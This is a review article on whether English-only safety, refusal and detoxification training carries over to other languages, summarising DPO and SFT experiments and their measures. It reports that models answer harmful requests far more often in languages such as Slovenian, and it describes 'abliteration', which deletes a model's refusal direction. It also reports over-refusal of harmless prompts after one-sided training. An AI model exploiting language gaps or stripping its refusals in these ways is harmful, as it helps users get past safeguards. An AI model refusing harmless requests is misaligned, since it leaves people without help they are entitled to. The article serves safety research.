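# Zero-shot transfer of English-only safety and detoxification training to other languages

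## What does it mean for English-only safety training to transfer?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text in many languages, then give it shorter rounds of training meant to make it useful and safe. Most safety training examples are in English, but many users write in other languages. Researchers use the term zero-shot cross-lingual transfer when a training step changes a model's behaviour in a language that was not in that step's data.

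Suppose a developer uses only English examples to teach a model to decline to forge a parent's signature on a school absence note. A pupil in Ljubljana then asks for the same note in Slovenian. The model learned Slovenian in its early training, so it can write the note, but its training included no Slovenian examples of refusal. If it declines anyway, the refusal has transferred; otherwise, the protection covers only requests in English. The model might also decline in English, or start declining every Slovenian request that mentions a school.

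Real models show gaps of this kind. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It gave harmful answers to 0.60% of harmful requests in English and 33.65% in Slovenian. For the larger 70B version, the figures were 3.29% and 7.43%.

### Why the examples are in English

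Of the 144 open datasets for testing or improving language model safety that *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed, published between June 2018 and December 2024, 113 (78.5%) were exclusively in English. Ten more covered only Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one dataset each. Most of these datasets are for testing, so the counts are a rough guide to what models train on. For training data itself, *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo et al., 2025) reports that languages other than English made up only 3% of the example answers that Meta trained Llama 3 to imitate, though this share covers all the examples, not just those about safety. Comparable figures are scarce because, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) notes, most leading labs do not disclose their preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that they train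 on.

Cost explains much of this. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) points out that native speakers who can write and judge harmful requests are slow and expensive to recruit. Machine translation misses local content, such as extremist movements and slurs specific to a place. Safety-trained models also often refuse to translate harmful prompts, which makes it harder to build safety data for new models. Research is similarly skewed towards English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely used languages other than English received minimal attention.

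*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a mismatch in training, where a model typically learns languages in a broad first stage and safety in a later stage that covers far fewer languages.

The first reports, from 2023 and 2024, were discouraging. *All Languages Matter* (2023) described models that gave safe answers in English and unsafe ones in other languages, and concluded that English safety training generalised only partly. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that the problem was worse in low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data, and that answers in those languages were also less relevant. Mustafa and Wu cite a 2024 estimate that harmful output was about three times as frequent in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*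 (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) still found the same general pattern across 50 studies, in which a model would refuse a request in English but often comply with the same request in a language less common in its training data.

The label "low-resource" is imprecise. It describes how much digital text a language has, not how many people speak it, so Bengali commonly gets the label despite having some 230 million native speakers, as Mustafa and Wu note. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani apply it to Polish and Czech, which other studies might well classify as higher-resource.

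Not all current models show the gap. In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues reported tests of eight open models on 200 harmful English requests and variants of them in 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to under 1% of requests both in English and in translation. The rate for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct rose from 0% in English to an average of 13.7% after translation, while the rate for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 13.0% to 5.3%.

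But the developers of these finished models combined many kinds of training in proportions that outsiders mostly can't see. A small gap might come from English training that transferred well, or from safety examples in many languages. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare the same model before and after a single training stage done only in English.

### What the training steps do

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes huge amounts of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make the fragment that actually comes next more probable. The model learns Slovenian grammar, chemistry and insults in the same process. After pretraining, it continues whatever text it gets and has not yet been trained to refuse requests.

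Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) goes on with example answers for the model to imitate. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, which for a prompt x and an example answer y is

loss = −log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. In safety training the example answer to a harmful request is typically a refusal. SFT shows the model what to write and never shows it what to avoid.

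In preference methods, someone compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as preferred (w) and the other as rejected (l). A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any answer a score, r. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a judge preferring w is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If w scores one point higher than l, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 95%. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of that chance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting version, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

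Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective reduces to a loss on the language model itself:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β · log[π(l) / π₀(l)] )

averaged over all pairs. (Each probability is conditional on the prompt, which the formula leaves out for brevity.) π is the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before it began. The first logarithm measures how far training has raised the preferred answer above its original probability, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first pulls ahead of the second. β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point: with a large β, a small shift in the probabilities already brings the loss down, and there is little pressure to go further.

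At the start π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss drops to 0.626. Each update raises the probability of w and lowers that of l, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate.

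The DPO loss has no term that refers to a language. Training on English pairs alone directly adjusts the probabilities of English answers, and the probability of a Slovenian answer changes only because the same weights produce both. Experiments are needed to determine whether it changes enough and in the right direction.

### Three tasks that go by the name of safety

"Does safety transfer?" is too coarse a question, because the word covers jobs that have rather little in common.

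In detoxification, the model has to continue the opening of a provocative sentence without insults, threats, slurs or obscenity. It doesn't need to decline anything, and a dull continuation is acceptable. Refusal training uses requests for help with something harmful, and the model has to identify what each request is for and decline it. Polite instructions for forging a prescription would pass a toxicity test because they contain no rude words, but they would fail a refusal test.

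A reward model takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a score. One trained on English transfers to Slovenian if it ranks Slovenian answers roughly as a Slovenian speaker would. It doesn't need to be able to write Slovenian to do this.

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) stress that refusal and detoxification are different tasks, because they reported broad transfer for detoxification, whereas earlier work on refusal had found little.

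### The measures

| Measure | Definition | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | The highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts | Lower |
| Toxicity probability | Share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Lower |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer | Lower |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses | Lower |
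| Language consistency | Share of answers in the language of the prompt | Higher |
| Language gap | Harm rate in another language minus harm rate in English, for the same model | Near zero, with both rates low |

The two toxicity measures follow *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), in which models continued each prompt 25 times and Perspective API scored the continuations. Perspective API is an automated tool that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. A score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic.

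Toxicity probability is a strict measure because it counts a prompt if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation independently has a 1 in 40 chance of being toxic, a model scores 47% with 25 continuations per prompt and 22% with ten. This complicates comparisons between studies, because Li and colleagues drew 25 continuations of 20 tokens (word fragments) each, while *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test set, used ten of up to 512 tokens. The score also depends on the prompts. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 88% on toxic English prompts and 48% on innocuous ones.

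The scorer has known faults. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 human-written documents but 80% on 100 texts from GPT-2. They also cite evidence that such tools overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity or is written in African American English. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active only until December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements exactly.

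Measuring attack success rate also requires a judge, usually another language model. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani had two classifiers label every answer and a third model settle disagreements, while Neuwinger and colleagues used a single judge. Differences of one or two percentage points between studies therefore mean very little.

A low attack success rate also does not imply a high refusal rate. Lim and colleagues trained models to be safe in Singlish, the English creole of Singapore. One model refused 76.5% of unsafe prompts and gave toxic answers to 5.5%, so at least 18% of prompts got neither. A model with little ability in a language may look safe in it because its answers are useless, even to an attacker.

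A model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero, so over-refusal should be reported alongside that rate. When Lim and colleagues applied DPO using only unsafe prompts, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.2% to 69.4%. Refusing always lowered the loss in that set-up, so nothing discouraged the model from refusing every prompt. But over-refusal figures depend on what counts as harmless. Expert raters who checked the data of Neuwinger and colleagues agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels, so some of the refusals counted as excessive may have been reasonable.

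The simplest way to measure language consistency is to run each answer through a language detector. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) uses a stricter test, passing an answer only if every line is in the user's language and checking separately for stray words. An English refusal of a Slovenian request counts as safe but fails on language consistency.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the language gap in Slovenian is 33.65 − 0.60, or about 33 percentage points. This gap describes one model at one time. It can shrink because Slovenian answers became safer or because English answers became less safe, so it cannot replace a comparison of the model before and after training.

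### How much transfers: two formulas

Let b be the harm rate in a given language before safety training, e the rate after English-only training, and m the rate after training that also includes the other languages. The harm rate can be toxicity probability or attack success rate, as long as all three use the same measure.

Harm removed = (b − e) / b

Gain recovered = (b − e) / (b − m)

Harm removed is the share of the original harm that English-only training eliminates. Gain recovered is the improvement from English-only training as a share of the improvement achievable with training data in other languages.

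Suppose a model produces harmful output in some language 60% of the time before safety training (b), 6% after English-only training (e) and 1% after multilingual training (m). English-only training then removes 90% of the harm (54/60) and recovers about 92% of the gain from multilingual training (54/59), but it leaves six times as much harm as multilingual training would. Whether the 90% reduction or the sixfold difference matters more depends on the use. A 90% reduction may be enough for occasional rude text. The remaining rate matters more for requests where a single harmful answer does damage and an attacker can keep trying.

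Gain recovered is unstable when b and m are close, because a one-point change in e can then move it by 50 percentage points. It exceeds 100% whenever English-only training leaves less harm than multilingual training, and either fraction is negative if English-only training makes a language worse while multilingual training would have helped. Averages over languages can hide one language that does much worse than the rest, and Mustafa and Wu criticise safety benchmarks for reporting only averages. If nine languages are at 1% and a tenth is at 51%, the average is 6%, the same e as in the example.

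### Where the training starts

The value of b depends on the model that the researcher picks, and so does the meaning of any fall from it.

A raw pretrained model has had no safety training, so b is high and any improvement in Slovenian must come from the English step. Starting with such a model tests whether English examples can create a behaviour in other languages that the model didn't already have. Li and colleagues mostly used raw pretrained models.

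Transfer is hard to show in a chat model that its developer has already made safe in several languages. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to only 0.65% of harmful requests in German, which leaves almost nothing for further training to remove. Good behaviour in German afterwards could just as well come from the developer's earlier work. Such a model is suited to the narrower question of whether extra English training strengthens or erodes existing protection.

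Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani took a third approach and started from "abliterated" models, whose refusals had been deliberately removed. The technique compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions, takes the average difference as a "refusal direction", and deletes that direction from the model's computation. For the 8B model, the average attack success rate across twelve European languages was 59.38% after removal, against 10.25% for the ordinary chat version. This gives a high b in a model that can already hold a conversation. But the model could previously refuse in more than one language, and the deletion may not have erased everything it had learned. Brief safety training in English might then restore earlier refusal behaviour in Slovenian instead of teaching it for the first time, which would make transfer look easier than it is from a raw model. The removal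 was also uneven across languages, as the abliterated 8B model gave harmful answers to 74.71% of requests in English but only 26.18% in German.

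## Does English detoxification training make models less toxic in other languages?

English detoxification training has made the tested models less toxic in other languages, as long as the training data included toxic text for the model to avoid. In two studies by separate teams, DPO on English pairs lowered average toxicity across other languages in every model. SFT on clean English text has worked much less well, and it made the output of several models more toxic.

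### What earlier work had found

The first experiments tested rewriting, in which a model receives a rude sentence and has to produce a polite one with the same meaning. *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models* (2022) tested whether multilingual models could do this in one language after training on the task only in another. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2023) summed up the result in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* by saying that training in English did not work for Russian, or vice versa.

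They then tried inserting an adapter, a small trainable layer, between a multilingual model's encoder, which processes the input, and its decoder, which generates the output. They froze everything else, trained the adapter on pairs of toxic and neutral English sentences, and gave the model Russian sentences to detoxify.

Later papers describe the outcome in opposite ways. Li and colleagues cite it as a case of limited transfer, while *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) cites it as evidence that detoxification can transfer. Each description fits one of the two models in the experiment. After English training, a classifier judged 34.0% of the Russian outputs from M2M100, a translation model, to be non-toxic, against 70.9% when the training included Russian pairs. For mBART, another multilingual model, the figures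 were 56.9% and 65.0%. Copying the input unchanged scores 7.2%, so on this measure English training gave M2M100 about 42%, and mBART about 86%, of the improvement they got when the training included Russian pairs.

Dementieva and colleagues had first trained mBART further on translating between English and Russian and on paraphrasing Russian. The model was given no Russian detoxification examples, but this extra training was close to the task. Three human annotators also checked 50 Russian sentences. They judged 72% of the outputs from the English-trained mBART to be non-toxic, faithful and fluent, against 82% for the best model trained on Russian. So transfer was possible in 2023, but it depended on the model, and the evidence covered one pair of languages.

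The other early evidence comes from *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, which compared two finished chat models built on Google's Gemma 7B. Developers had tuned both on English-only preference data, using human judgments for one and AI judgments for the other. The model tuned on AI judgments was less toxic in English, and the one tuned on human judgments was less toxic in the other languages. This comparison can't really support a finding about transfer, though it is sometimes read as one. There are no measurements from before the preference training, so we can't tell whether either model became less toxic in the other languages. The preference data also covered general quality rather than targeting toxicity.

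### The 2024 experiment

Li and colleagues used DPO with pairs made for detoxification, taken from an earlier English-only study. Each of the 24,576 prompts is a passage from Wikipedia with two machine-written continuations, one non-toxic (preferred) and one toxic (rejected). A typical item might give the chart history of a pop song, followed by one bland continuation and one with swearing.

They trained six models on this set: mGPT, two sizes of BLOOM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya-23. All are raw pretrained models except Aya-23, which Cohere had already tuned to follow instructions in 23 languages.

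The test prompts came from RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 provocative sentence openings per language. Professional translators adapted many of these from English, and others were written by hand to draw out toxicity specific to a culture. Around 40% of the openings contain toxic words. The models had trained on neutral encyclopaedia prompts in English, but in the test they had to continue hostile sentences in languages such as Korean and Arabic. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for every prompt in 17 languages, more than 400,000 in all, and Perspective API scored them.

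| Model | Weights trained | Toxicity probability before | After | Harm removed | Expected maximum toxicity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% | 0.502 → 0.157 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% | 0.493 → 0.185 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Adapter | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% | 0.517 → 0.269 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Adapter | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% | 0.557 → 0.314 |
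| Llama 3 (8B) | Adapter | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% | 0.613 → 0.298 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | Adapter | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% | 0.559 → 0.303 |

These effects are large for training that contained no text in 16 of the 17 languages. But after training, Aya-23 still produced at least one toxic continuation for almost a quarter of the prompts.

The averages include English, one of the 17 languages, so they slightly overstate how well the training transfers. Even if the English toxicity rate had fallen from 100% to zero, the most extreme case possible, the average rate across the other 16 languages would still have fallen by about 90% for mGPT and 54% for Aya-23. The averages also hide differences between languages, and in mGPT, Hindi, Korean and Czech improved least.

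### Did adapters weaken the effect in larger models?

The two smallest models improved most, but they were also trained differently. Li and colleagues updated every weight in mGPT and BLOOM-1.7B. For the four larger models they used QLoRA, a method that needs less memory because it freezes the original weights in compressed form and trains small added matrices, which made up less than 2% of the parameters. They think this difference in training is very likely why the larger models improved less.

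To check, they trained BLOOM-1.7B with and without adapters, keeping the data, settings and number of steps the same. The version with adapters stayed more toxic, which is decent evidence that adapters weaken the effect of detoxification training.

The comparison doesn't show that adapters account for the whole difference. Nobody fully trained one of the 7B or 8B models, which would have tested this directly. The comparison also used the same learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) for both methods. In mGPT, higher learning rates reduced toxicity further but made the output somewhat less fluent, so an adapter with a higher rate might have closed some of the gap. Something about the starting model must matter too, because the four larger models all had adapters and are similar in size, yet the harm removed ranges from 59% to 71%.

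### Does the model need to see toxic examples?

Neplenbroek and colleagues took the same preference pairs to chat models and added a comparison with SFT. They started with seven instruction-tuned models and dropped three that too often continued a text in the wrong language. That left Aya 23, Aya Expanse (its successor), Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model went through three kinds of English training, always with adapters:

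- SFT on about 95,000 reader comments from news websites, chosen because fewer than 10% of annotations called them toxic
- SFT on the preferred continuations from the DPO pairs, without the rejected ones
- DPO on the full pairs

The test prompts, sampling and scorer matched those of Li and colleagues. The table gives expected maximum toxicity, averaged over the non-English languages.

| Model | Before | SFT on news comments | SFT on preferred continuations | DPO on full pairs |
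|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.571 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.341 |

DPO lowered toxicity by 37% to 41% in three of the four models, but by only 11% in Gemma 2. (The paper elsewhere gives Gemma 2's starting score as 0.481, which would make the drop 8%.) Aya 23's 41% drop is close to the 46%, with English included, that Li and colleagues' figures imply for the same model. This is the closest result to a direct replication so far.

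A model could lower its toxicity score in German by switching to English, so Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only continuations in the prompt's language. Scoring all continuations gave almost the same averages. The improvement is therefore not just a by-product of wrong-language output, although such output became more common in Llama 3.1.

SFT raised toxicity in all eight cases. The runs on preferred continuations are more informative because they used the same prompts and preferred continuations as DPO. Training on these alone raised toxicity slightly, whereas DPO, which also uses the dispreferred continuations, greatly reduced it.

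A plausible explanation is that SFT makes a harmless sentence more likely after a Wikipedia passage, but this has little effect after a hostile opening, where the natural continuation is often more hostility. DPO can directly lower the probability of abusive words, and that reduction seems to hold in contexts very different from the training prompts.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also read samples of the output. Models trained with SFT on the preferred continuations produced the most explicit abuse. Those trained on news comments tended to repeat toxic parts of the prompt or to continue it with text that was harmful but contained no slurs. After DPO, the models often treated the hostile prompt as a quotation in a news story and continued the story. The least toxic continuations from the original models already did this, so DPO may have made an existing pattern more common rather than introduced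 a new one.

The comparison between SFT and DPO is imperfect because the SFT learning rate was 30 times higher and SFT has no counterpart to the DPO term that keeps a model close to its starting point. Some of the rise in toxicity could therefore come from damage to the chat models' existing safety training. Such damage can't fully explain the results, because SFT on the preferred continuations also failed to detoxify the raw pretrained versions of the models.

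A smaller experiment mostly supports the same conclusion. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained four models on 300 neutral sentences from a single language and had them complete toxic sentences in several languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, English training changed average toxicity by less than three points in Aya 23, Aya Expanse and BLOOM-7B1, usually increasing it. (The paper's text attributes a small improvement in Aya 23 to English training, but that figure is in the Arabic row of the table for Aya Expanse.) When the same three models completed neutral sentences, toxicity was 6 to 11 points higher after English training.

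Two results complicate the picture. In the fourth model, mT5, average toxicity fell from 24.5 to 9.8 after English training, but training in any of the other six languages lowered it by almost as much. This suggests that fine-tuning of any kind changed what mT5 wrote. In the other three models, training on Spanish lowered toxicity by 8 to 11 points. If that holds up, clean text can sometimes be enough, and English may be a poor source language for it. The evidence is too weak to rely on heavily, because there were 300 sentences per language and the labelling of the tables is somewhat confused.

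Dementieva and colleagues had partial success with SFT, which fits the view that models need toxic examples. Each training example in their rewriting task pairs a toxic input sentence with a neutral target.

The need for rejected examples probably depends on the task and the data. In a parallel experiment on social stereotypes, Neplenbroek and colleagues found the reverse result, with SFT reducing bias more than DPO. But their SFT data consisted of sentences that annotators had edited to vary gender, ethnicity or age, which counters stereotypes directly, whereas ordinary polite comments don't counter toxicity in that way. Their DPO set also had only 1,100 pairs.

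### What the tests leave out

Both DPO studies used the same English preference pairs, test prompts and scorer. Their agreement shows that the result is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence about whether other English data would work as well.

Neither team trained a model on toxic and non-toxic pairs in the target languages, so it is unknown how much of the gain from such training English-only DPO recovers. Korean pairs might have reduced toxicity in Korean only as much as English pairs did, or much more. Krasnodębska and colleagues made this kind of comparison for refusal training, but the best available figures for detoxification are still those for Russian rewriting.

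The continuations are also only twenty tokens long, which is a sentence at most. A model can turn an insult into a news quotation in a few words, and the test ends before any return to abuse could appear. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* would be a harder test, since its prompts average about 400 tokens and mostly come from real web pages. The multilingual models that its developers compared produced more toxic text on it than on RTP-LX. Neplenbroek and colleagues left it out because they lacked the computing power.

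The evidence also relies on a single automatic scorer, Perspective API. A consistent bias in its scores has limited effect on a before-and-after comparison because it affects both measurements. If the tool overrates toxicity in German, as some research has found, both German scores will be too high. Comparisons between languages are less reliable, particularly since the tool uses separate classifiers for German and Portuguese. Its developers have also retrained it repeatedly, so small differences between studies from different years may reflect changes in the tool.

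A more serious problem arises if training changes the kind of toxicity. A model might stop using slurs but express the same hostility in polite words, which an automatic scorer could easily miss. Neplenbroek and colleagues print an example in which Llama 3.1, after DPO, continued an antisemitic letter without slurs but accused Jews of theft. One example can't show how common this is. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* compared Perspective API with Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, on English text. Their scores correlated at 0.78, but Perspective API was better at spotting explicit abuse and Llama Guard was better at spotting subtler harm. Scoring the DPO-trained models with both kinds of tool would help, but neither study did so.

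Translated prompts have a related weakness. An English insult may be mild or meaningless in Japanese, and local forms of abuse may have no English equivalent. RTP-LX includes some hand-written prompts for this reason, but Li and colleagues did not analyse culture-specific toxicity separately. But when *PolygloToxicityPrompts* machine-translated toxic web text into nine languages, the toxicity scores of originals and translations still correlated fairly well, at 0.725.

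The biggest gap is in the choice of languages. Perspective API supports 17, so that is where the testing stopped:

- Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English and French
- German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Korean
- Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish

Li and colleagues describe the languages they cover as high- and mid-resource. The list doesn't include Slovenian or any language of sub-Saharan Africa. There is no measurement of whether English DPO reduces toxicity in languages with very little text online.

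### Later work and newer models

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that cross-lingual transfer of safety is unreliable, especially for low-resource languages and those with rich systems of word endings. This conclusion is compatible with English DPO working well in the languages that Perspective API supports, because the survey covers many kinds of safety and many methods, including filters and rewriting systems. The survey also warns that detoxification can suppress legitimate dialect and talk about identity. Toxicity scores would not capture that loss and might even improve because of it.

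Other recent experiments address slightly different questions. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers Tatar, a low-resource language, using training data from 14 other languages. But its task is rewriting toxic text, and it starts from a model that already had detoxification training, so it can't isolate the effect of English examples. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), another survey, describes work on unlearning, which removes specific behaviour from a trained model. In that work, researchers eliminated toxic output across languages by applying unlearning to harmful responses in both English and the content's original language.

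None of this work repeats the DPO experiment on a current model. The newest models with before-and-after results are Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, all released in 2024 and tested at 9 billion parameters or fewer. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a later or much larger model.

Aya Expanse had already had multilingual preference training and multilingual safety tuning, yet English DPO still cut its expected maximum toxicity in other languages by 40%. This suggests that the method may also help newer models that have had safety training in many languages. The size of the effect is hard to predict, because the same data and method produced reductions of 41% in Aya 23 and about 10% in Gemma 2.

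## Does English-only refusal training carry over to other languages?

In the most direct experiment so far, English-only refusal training carried over well to most of the languages tested. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that DPO on English examples reduced harmful answers by more than 90% on average across eleven other European languages. But their larger model still gave harmful answers to about a fifth of harmful requests in Slovenian. Earlier experiments, mostly with SFT, found much weaker transfer. Some recently released models are still far easier to misuse in other languages than in English.

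### The early experiments

*The Language Barrier* first tested GPT-4 on harmful English requests machine-translated into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. The team translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 classify them as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. Excluding irrelevant answers, 0% to 2% were harmful in the high-resource languages, compared with 25% to 38% in the low-resource languages, which included Hausa, Igbo and Maori.

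To see whether training could close this gap, the team trained Llama 2 7B, a raw pretrained model, on HH-RLHF, a public English dataset of human preferences between answers. Some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs used a translation of the dataset into a single language. Others combined ten languages: five high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Khalkha Mongolian and Urdu).

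SFT in a single high-resource language lowered the harmful rate only in high-resource languages. This is the result that later papers tend to cite as evidence that refusal doesn't transfer, and for languages like Hausa it is a clear negative. But training on all ten languages didn't do much for the low-resource ones either:

| Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource languages | Harmful rate, low-resource languages |
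|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| SFT in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| SFT, then RLHF, in ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

So the lack of Hausa examples can't be the main reason Hausa stayed unsafe. The raw model gave a relevant answer to only about a quarter of the low-resource requests, and a model that can barely follow a request is unlikely to recognise it as harmful. *The Language Barrier* attributes this to the small amount of low-resource text in pretraining, which seems plausible. The training was also fairly weak everywhere, since more than half of the relevant answers in high-resource languages were still harmful afterwards.

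According to Krasnodębska and colleagues, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2024) introduced a test set called MultiJail and a method, Self-Defence, for generating SFT data that mixes safety examples with general ones. Self-Defence was proposed as a remedy for unsafe answers in many languages, so it provides little evidence of how far English-only training carries over. MultiJail, which is still in use, consists of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages.

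An early result also suggested that models could refuse in other languages more often than they did. *All Languages Matter* reports that changing the prompt, with no further training, cut unsafe answers in Russian from 13.0% to 2.7%.

### Training models whose refusals had been removed

Krasnodębska and colleagues built the RefusEU dataset to compare English-only and multilingual refusal training under the same conditions. They had language models write harmful questions directly in each of 12 European languages, covering 14 categories of harm, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. The questions came in ten styles, including slang, role play and false claims of scientific authority.

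Each question has a preferred answer that refuses and a rejected answer that complies. Llama 3.1 70B generated the refusals, and an abliterated copy of it generated the harmful answers. Filtering left 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test questions in each language.

They then applied DPO to abliterated 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, using four different mixes:

- English only (2,889 examples)
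- six high-resource languages, including English (17,334)
- all 12 languages in equal numbers, called the balanced mix (34,668)
- the 11 languages other than English (31,779)

The 8B model's average attack success rate across all 12 languages fell from 59.4% to 2.5% after English-only training and to 3.5% after training on the balanced mix. The 70B model's rate fell from 67.9% to 5.1% and 0.5%, respectively. These averages include English, which can't count as transfer, so the next table leaves it out. The paper classes Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

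| Model and languages | Before | After English only | After balanced mix | Harm removed by English only | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, all 11 other languages | 58.0% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 95% | 102% |
| 8B, five high-resource | 56.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 97% | 98% |
| 8B, six low-resource | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 94% | 105% |
| 70B, all 11 other languages | 66.7% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 92% | 92% |
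| 70B, five high-resource | 64.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 98% | 98% |
| 70B, six low-resource | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 87% | 88% |

By either fraction, most of the effect of refusal training carried over to languages that were not in the training data. But in the six low-resource languages, the 70B model was still about 12 times as likely to give a harmful answer after English-only training as after the balanced mix.

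### Is English alone insufficient?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that aligning models only in English is insufficient for safety in other languages, but their results for the 8B model don't show this. English-only training left that model slightly safer than the balanced mix did, and the mix without English left it safer still, with an average attack success rate of 2.1% across all 12 languages. They write that the balanced mix gave the lowest attack success rates for both models, but in their table it has the highest 8B average of the four. They also write that, in separate runs that each used one language, training on English gave the lowest rates.

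The 70B results do support the conclusion. After English-only training, the model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. The balanced mix reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. In French, Spanish, Portuguese and German, the English-only model's rate was 1.4% or lower, so the problem is concentrated in a few languages.

It is less clear that the missing languages caused this, because the balanced mix also had 12 times as many examples. If each processor handled its own examples, as is usual, the settings in the paper imply that the 70B model received about 180 updates in the English-only run and about 2,200 in the balanced run. The 8B model would have received about 360 and 4,300. So the 70B model, which did worse after English-only training, probably had half as many updates as the 8B model at the same learning rate. Those updates were enough to cut its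 attack success rate in English to 0.05%, but perhaps not enough for Slovenian.

The mix of six high-resource languages had six times as many examples as the English-only set but none in Slovenian or Slovak, and it left the 70B model at 11.1% in Slovenian and 5.8% in Slovak. The balanced mix had only twice as many examples as the six-language mix, yet the rates fell much further. This is some evidence that having examples in the language matters, not just the total number. A run with 34,668 English examples, or with 2,889 examples spread over the 12 languages, would have properly separated the effect of language from the effect of the number of examples.

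The data also differed in quality. In a manual review of 100 examples per language, the rejected answer was dangerous in 93 of the English examples but only 57 of the German ones and 63 of the French and Latvian ones. DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, so an English example may have been more useful than one in another language. This could partly explain why the 8B model gained nothing on average from the other languages.

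Small differences in these results mean little, because each training mix was run only once. The 70B model trained on every language except English gave harmful answers to 8.3% of requests in Polish, even though its training data included Polish. When the training data covered only the six high-resource languages, which don't include Polish, the rate was 0.1%. Polish examples seem unlikely to make a model less safe in Polish, so this difference could be chance. The 18-point gap in Slovenian is harder to attribute to chance.

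The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. On this test, a modest amount of English training worked as well as multilingual training for the 8B model. For the 70B model, it was enough in the larger languages but left a serious weakness in some smaller ones.

### New refusals or old ones?

Both models could refuse before abliteration, so the English examples might only have revived old refusals in Slovenian.

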